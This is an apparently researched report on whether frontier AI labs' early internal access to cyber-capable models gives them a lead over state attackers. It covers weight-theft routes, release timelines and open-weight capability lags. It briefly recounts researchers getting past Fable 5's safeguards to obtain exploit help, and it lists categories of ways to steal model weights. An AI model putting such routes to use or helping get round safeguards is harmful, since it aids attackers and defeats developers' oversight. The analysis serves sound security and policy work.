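# Do frontier AI labs' early models give them a lead over state attackers?

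## The claim that labs get a head start, and what it rests on

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2025 their models could find real mistakes in widely used software, and in 2026 the models became good at turning such mistakes into working attacks. A lab can use a new model internally before releasing it, so for a while it may have a tool for attacking and repairing software that nobody outside can match. Foreign intelligence services want the labs' models. The hopeful argument is that a lab can use its new model to repair its own systems and be safe by the time those services catch up.

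### What a state would steal

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, so they hold what it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are the main thing to guard. Producing them takes huge amounts of computing and data. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model costs far less. To run a stolen one, a thief needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout of its network, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

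When customers use a closed model through its developer, the developer can monitor their requests and block some of them. It cannot do this when someone runs a stolen copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked permanently.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models without having to steal them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that this makes misuse harder to monitor than access through a developer's own interface. A state attacker, meaning an intelligence or military hacking service or a group that works for one, has reason to steal a closed frontier model. Theft would save it the cost of training and give it a model that no outside company can switch off.

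The labs act as if they expect state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also disclosed in its share-listing documents that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and that it expects more to do so.

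### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an Anthropic model found in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and reserves one number to mean that no piece is there. Ordinary frames have a handful of pieces. In a frame with 65,536 pieces, which only an attacker would build, a real piece gets the reserved number, and the program then writes data where it should not and crashes. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a security flaw in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Reviewers and automated tests missed it for the next sixteen years.

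An exploit is working code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. Most flaws are never exploited. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The FFmpeg flaw will probably never be exploited either, since Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a demonstration that triggers a flaw proves the flaw exists and is reachable, but leaves open whether an attacker could do any harm with it. Attackers often have to combine several flaws to do harm, because modern systems have layers of defenses. One of the exploits that Carlini and colleagues reported needed four flaws to break out of a web browser.

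A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to respond. An N-day is a flaw that someone has disclosed or fixed but that remains on machines whose owners have not updated them. N-days also do plenty of damage. According to RAND, the breach of the password company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had come out.

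### How models came to find and exploit flaws

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, dates the first practical results of AI finding software flaws to the summer of 2024. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program built around a language model found and repaired a flaw in the widely used database SQLite without human help. In the spring of 2025, a team at Berkeley used the best models of the time to find 15 zero-days in public code.

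Carlini and colleagues used a simple method a year later. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network.

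AI models became good at finding software flaws before they became good at exploiting them, but their ability to build exploits then improved quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, they got 181 working exploits. Cheng and colleagues reported a similar jump on a broader test, which academic researchers had built from 898 flaws that already had fixes. With two hours per flaw and some of the usual protections switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the flaws by the intended route, and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

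Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these tasks. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same gains make the model better at repairing flaws. It is therefore uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) left that question open and held that the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to the models.

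### How RAND grades attackers and defences

State attackers' operations range from routine intrusions to efforts that a government would spend years on. RAND sorts operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale unchanged to the theft of research ideas.

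| Category | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
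| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities |

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror these categories. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. A system at SL3 can likely withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. A system at SL4 can likely withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, and a top cyber power can run more than a hundred of these a year. A system at SL5 could plausibly withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.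 EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

RAND also listed 38 ways someone might get at a lab's weights, in nine categories. The categories include running unauthorised code through software flaws, stealing passwords, finding forgotten copies of the weights on less protected machines, tampering with equipment from suppliers, breaking in physically, and bribing or blackmailing employees. A lab that defends well against some categories can still have its weights stolen through another.

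### The claim and its four premises

Anthropic made the most prominent version of the claim when it announced Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies and software maintainers access under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents this staged access as a step towards giving defenders a "durable advantage". A durable advantage is an ambitious goal, because the same announcement warned that such capabilities would soon spread.

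Carlini and colleagues argue from precedent that an advantage would outlast the exclusive access that created it. Their example is fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Today fuzzers are a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way, because defenders can eventually use them to remove flaws before new code ships. They concede that attackers might gain in the short term if labs release their models carelessly.

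The policy idea is older than Glasswing. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) restate a proposal they helped develop in 2025 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Under the proposal, called differential access, developers would shape who can use cyber-capable models to widen the gap between defenders and attackers. They would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone who might use them for defence, manage access to riskier ones, and by default deny the most dangerous to all but a few selected defenders. The proposal also suggested small coalitions of labs and "keystone defenders", firms whose software everybody else depends on. Its examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners.

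These arguments concern the world's software in general. The claim looks even stronger for a lab's own systems, because the lab gets the model before any other defender, without needing a partner programme, and knows its own code and machines. Each flaw it finds and removes is gone for good, so a few months of exclusive use give lasting protection. By the time a state attacker obtains an equally capable model, the lab has already searched and repaired the systems the attacker would target.

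For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The lab has the capability first.
2. State attackers lack an equivalent for some months.
3. The lab can turn those months into better security.
4. What the lab secures covers the routes that attackers use.

The head start is the time in which defenders can use a capability that attackers cannot. The first two premises determine how long it lasts, and the other two determine how useful it is.

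Any of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold. A state might reach the capability before the lab does and keep quiet about it. Or the lab might be first but have it to itself for only a few weeks, because attackers copy the model or find another that is nearly as good. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic forecast that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. After that, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the race depends on the relative capabilities of the two sides.

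Labs might also have enough months and still waste them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which provides time but doesn't cure anyone. A list of flaws protects no one until somebody has written, tested and installed the fixes. Even a lab that did all of this perfectly could lose its model's weights to an employee who has permission to handle them and a reason to sell them. Someone who applied for a job under a false name could also steal them without exploiting a software flaw.

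The premises partly depend on each other, though. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that restricting a powerful model to a few users makes it a more valuable target, and that the restriction works only if the developer and its partners can keep the model secure. A state attacker that steals the weights has an equivalent model the same day. The length of the head start therefore depends in part on the security that the head start is supposed to make possible.

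How much a lead in models improves a lab's security depends partly on how quickly the lab can fix the flaws its models find. Suppose a lab starts using a new model in January, and no state attacker has its equal until July. In the first week, the model finds a serious flaw in the software that controls who can log in to the servers holding the weights. The engineers have to write a fix that does not lock out the researchers, test it, and install it on every machine. They finish in September, so from July until then an attacker with an equally good model could find the flaw while it is still open. If they had finished in February, the fix would have kept protecting the lab long after its lead in models ended. A lab can also improve its security without a lead in models, for instance by moving spare copies of the weights to machines with no network connection.

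## How long a lab has a model before anyone else does

A lab's head start begins with its private lead, the time between its first internal use of a model and the first use by anyone outside the lab. Labs give outsiders access in stages, so the private lead usually ends well before the public gets the model.

### The stages of a release

While a model trains, its developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints or snapshots. Only the staff who train and test the model work with these. Some copies have no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report of test results published with the model, calls these "helpful only" versions. Companies often use such versions for research because a model that complies with every request is more useful there (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). They are also more useful for security work,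 since engineers testing whether someone could break into their own servers need a model that will attempt it.

Next, employees across the company use the model on the company's own code and machines, where it may have permission to run programs and change live systems. Some models are never released outside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent.

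Outside testers often get a checkpoint shortly before release. They include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private groups such as METR, which measures what models can do without human help. Strictly speaking, the lab's private lead ends when these testers get access, but they study the model and don't use it to fix vulnerable systems. Vetted defenders do that work. They are companies and software maintainers that the lab selects to use the model for security work on their own products. The public usually gets the model last, with safeguards that block some of what the earlier groups could do. A lab can skip stages or change their order.

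### Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic has published enough dates to reconstruct the release of Mythos Preview almost completely. Early signs in training suggested the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic feared it might damage internal systems, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before giving it to staff at large. The first early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026.

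At least one outside company was using the model in March. When Anthropic announced it on April 7, the security firm Palo Alto Networks said it had had access for "the past few weeks", SecurityBrief reported. Anthropic named eleven launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. IBM, another partner, did not get access until May, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

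| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| March, exact day unknown | At least one launch partner has access | 5 to 35 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, and some partners get Mythos 5 | 105 |

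Anthropic began using the model internally six weeks before the announcement, but outside testers had it for part of that time. If Palo Alto Networks' "few weeks" of early access were two to four, Anthropic had the model to itself for two to four weeks, or less if other outside testers started sooner. The starting date is also approximate, because the people who trained the model had snapshots before February 24, and the rest of the staff received an early version that day. Anthropic opened the programme to the second, larger group of partners eight weeks after the announcement, and the public release followed a week later.

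When those 15 weeks ended, the public got only part of what Anthropic had. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same new model with different safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards pass requests for help with risky cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its users get roughly the older model's ability on those tasks. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which was modestly better at these tasks than Mythos Preview. An attacker who signed up for Fable 5 and could not get around its safeguards still lacked the capability that Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

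### Other models and OpenAI's approach

Delaney and Acharya argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies before release. They cited an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. They considered the delay dangerous because the hidden models are the ones most worth stealing, but they also thought security firms could use those models to repair software before attackers had anything similar. They called this period an "adaptation buffer". Project Glasswing put much the same idea into practice the following spring.

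Later figures suggest that labs have a model to themselves for weeks more often than months. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. For GPT-5, launched in August 2025, they could document only three weeks of testing by an outside group, but they say OpenAI may have had the model for longer. They report that these periods have generally become shorter, though their exact length is often unknown.

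When a lab has not published the date it first used a model internally, the next best evidence is the date outside testers received a checkpoint. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from public documents, using research done by an AI model and spot-checked by a person. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before release and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are minimums for the lab's own use, since a lab must have a model before it can share it. They also show how late the first outsiders tend to get access. If a lab works with a model for two months and gives testers access only in the last week, it has the model to itself for nearly all of that time.

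OpenAI arranged its stages differently from Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published that December, the company announced that it would soon offer people working on cyber defence enhanced capabilities in its latest models. The resulting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, mainly changes what the model will refuse to do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

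- The default level is GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for general users.
- Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing fixes.
- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also carries out authorised test attacks, under stricter identity checks and controls on the account.

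OpenAI showed how the three versions differ using a flaw that was already public. The default model refused to write a working exploit for it. The version for approved defenders wrote one but refused to aim it at a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live machines and used it to break into a local test service.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks before it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders on May 7. It said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than the ordinary model but not much more capable. These defenders therefore had little or no head start. They could use abilities that safeguards blocked for everyone else, which helps only while those safeguards hold. An update in June raised capability somewhat. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, according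 to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

Neowin contrasted Anthropic, which gave access to a few selected companies, with OpenAI, which had opened an earlier cyber model to thousands of developers in April. Anthropic's approach gives a few defenders more time, while OpenAI's gives many more developers a somewhat weaker advantage.

### What makes the private lead shorter or longer

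The main pressure to release early is money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink, so each week of delay is expensive. Customers also push for early release. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

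A lab may also keep a model to itself if it speeds up AI research, because selling access would help rivals. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 researchers who clearly answered the question, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One thought that labs would use their largest models to train cheaper ones and sell only those, partly so that competitors could not copy the large model through its outputs. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, and labs have so far kept releasing strong models. If labs do start keeping some models internal, there will be no set date when their lead with those models ends.

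Safety work delays general release. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. In the month before launch it had doubled the number of people working on the problem, and it accepted safeguards so broad that they also blocked many harmless requests.

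Governments can add weeks to this period. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 set up a framework in which developers give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for those days in their release plans. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait much longer than a month, because trusted partners get the model first.

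Such a review can delay defensive work, because the lab keeps using the model while companies that might use it to fix their software have to wait. If Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days for review, counted from the first day of internal use, no Glasswing partner could have started using Mythos Preview before March 26.

OpenAI had a similar delay that same month. The US government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, the first such request the government had made to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported on June 26 that OpenAI had agreed and that customers needed government clearance to use the model. CAISI tested it, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according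 to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) dated the general release to July 9, 13 days after the restricted one.

### When the US government cut off access

Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 three days after they got it. On the evening of Friday, June 12, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

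The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* also reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what the Amazon report described.

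The government restored access in steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that these were about 100 US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

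Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that the developer's host country can withdraw them within days. Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger is greater in the future than now, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

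The harm to defenders in June was probably modest for other reasons too. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which on a plain reading includes Mythos Preview, a model nearly as good as Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. OpenAI also released its improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders during the suspension. Still, a company that had moved its security work to Mythos 5 lost access to the model overnight, while an attacker running an open-weight model on its own computers was unaffected. As Anthropic described the directive, the lab's American employees could also keep using both suspended models, so the lab's lead over its partners grew for two weeks.

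### Why a lab's suppliers start later

A lab needs those partners because other organisations write much of the software it runs. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing; NVIDIA, which designs AI chips; Cisco, which makes network equipment; and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. Customers could reach Mythos Preview through all three cloud providers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, limited access to organisations on an approved list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

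Suppose a network switch in the lab's data centre has a serious flaw in its software. The lab may have had a model that could find the flaw since February, but the lab cannot read the manufacturer's private source code. Even if it finds the flaw another way, it usually has to wait for the manufacturer to write a fix. Open-source software is easier because the lab can read the code, then write and install its own fix. Anthropic spent part of its early weeks with Mythos Preview on other people's software, and by April 7 it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system.

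A launch partner that began using the model in mid-March started about three weeks after Anthropic. The organisations that joined in the June expansion, including hardware makers and many vendors whose code others depend on, started at least 14 weeks after Anthropic and had to meet its security requirements first. In June Anthropic repeated its researchers' May forecast that others would have comparable models in six to twelve months, and it warned that some companies might release theirs without safeguards. On that forecast, Anthropic would have the model for about nine to fifteen months, counted from its first internal use, before others had comparable ones. A supplier that joined in June would have it for six to twelve months at most.

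Most suppliers were not in Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations were in the programme in early June.

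## How far attackers' models trail the strongest ones

A supplier that gets a model late may still have enough time if attackers get an equally good one even later. Attackers who want to escape a developer's monitoring can use open-weight models, the strongest of which come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A state may also have an unreleased domestic model, but outsiders cannot test it. Published measurements therefore compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones.

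### How to compute a capability lag

The capability lag is the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored as high on the same tasks. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, did about as well in cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February, so GLM-5.2 trailed by a little over four months.

Deciding what counts as an equal score is harder, because models have different strengths and testers rarely run every model on every test. The US testing centre CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

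p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. It then plots the abilities against release dates and draws one trend line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

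On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its spring 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

A lag measured between release dates leaves out the weeks when only the lab had the closed model, so those weeks must be added to get the lab's full lead. The lag also shows only how long open models took to match an earlier closed model, and they may need much longer to match today's best. If a lab released a far stronger model tomorrow, the measured lag would hardly change, although attackers would have further to go.

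### What the tests ask a model to do

The simplest cyber tests are short, self-contained puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of these "narrow" tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. A model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small target, work out what a program does without its source code, or break some cryptography. Eighteen of the 70 need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

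ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests only the second half of an attack, which is exploiting a known flaw. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its progress is measured in 16 steps. The first steps involve reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and later ones involve reading and changing memory the model should not be able to touch. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any instructions. A model's score is the share of all these steps that it reaches, so it can earn a fair number of points without ever finishing an exploit.

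"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that AISI uses to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works alone. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Real companies have defenders and alarms, so a good result shows that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network but is little evidence that it could attack a well-guarded one.

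### Measurements from 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek's model and was not among the leaders in cyber even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore at least seven months, and AISI's range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models.

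AISI had also tested open models released between January and September 2025, which trailed by six to ten months, so the gap has since narrowed. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has few such networks and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, not only when it lacks hacking skill. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

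CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months, but across a broader range of skills. Its tests gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 from August 2025. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and a model may have seen public test questions in training. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public material.

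CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the model equal to GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months, and to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, a lag of four months. The cyber result agrees with AISI's on the narrow tasks, though the two institutes used different tests.

Both institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released, but they did not give a lag in months. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole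 network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The most recent measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the index and scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

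| Tester, 2026 | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, one of them cyber | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests combined | About 4 months |
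| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen cyber tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from comparing different models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and different abilities, such as general ability and skill at hacking. The lag also varies from one skill to another for no obvious reason. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag across general tests of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Timing matters too, because open models improve in jumps. The lag is short just after a strong release, then grows by a day every day until the next one, provided the closed labs keep improving. The estimates of four months in July and six to seven in October are therefore poor evidence that attackers are falling behind again, particularly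 since different groups made them using different tests.

The best open model is about four to seven months behind the strongest models. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, may partly explain why the lag is so short.

### A larger gap in building exploits

An average over many tests can make two models look close when only one of them can carry out an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a bit over two fifths of the American average, but it reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average. All of Kimi K3's points came from lower steps, such as crashing the program or tampering with its memory.

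Anthropic's Mythos Preview was also much further ahead of GLM-5.2 in exploits than in other cyber skills, a difference that a combined score doesn't show. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 65.6 and 39.3. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, with 70.5 percent, but much worse on ExploitBench, with 40.7.

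Easy tests also hide gaps between models. The leading models now all score in the low to mid-eighties on CyberGym, which tests whether they can reproduce known software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers the test essentially saturated, meaning that scores are about as high as flaws in the test allow. If a combined score includes many tests like this, a model that has fallen behind on the hard ones still looks close to the leaders.

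The gap in finding flaws is probably smaller than the gap in exploiting them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily inspected tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A lab should therefore not assume that attackers without the newest model can't find a flaw, though they may have trouble turning it into an attack.

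### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI measured the jump by drawing a trend line through the cyber scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Most of the tests behind these scores concern exploits, so the result mainly applies to exploits.

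Some commentators had disagreed, saying that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to two versions of the model. Some testers had used an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners got a stronger version in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the same difference. The newer checkpoint took over The Last Ones, a simulated network, in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. In three of ten attempts, it also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before. A lab's internal lead can thus grow between announcements, without a new model name that outsiders would notice.

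Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, which open models normally trail by four to seven months. If they had kept following that trend at the same distance, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, reaching its level between March and June 2027.

### Whether a downloadable model has matched it

They came close much sooner. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had specifically trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

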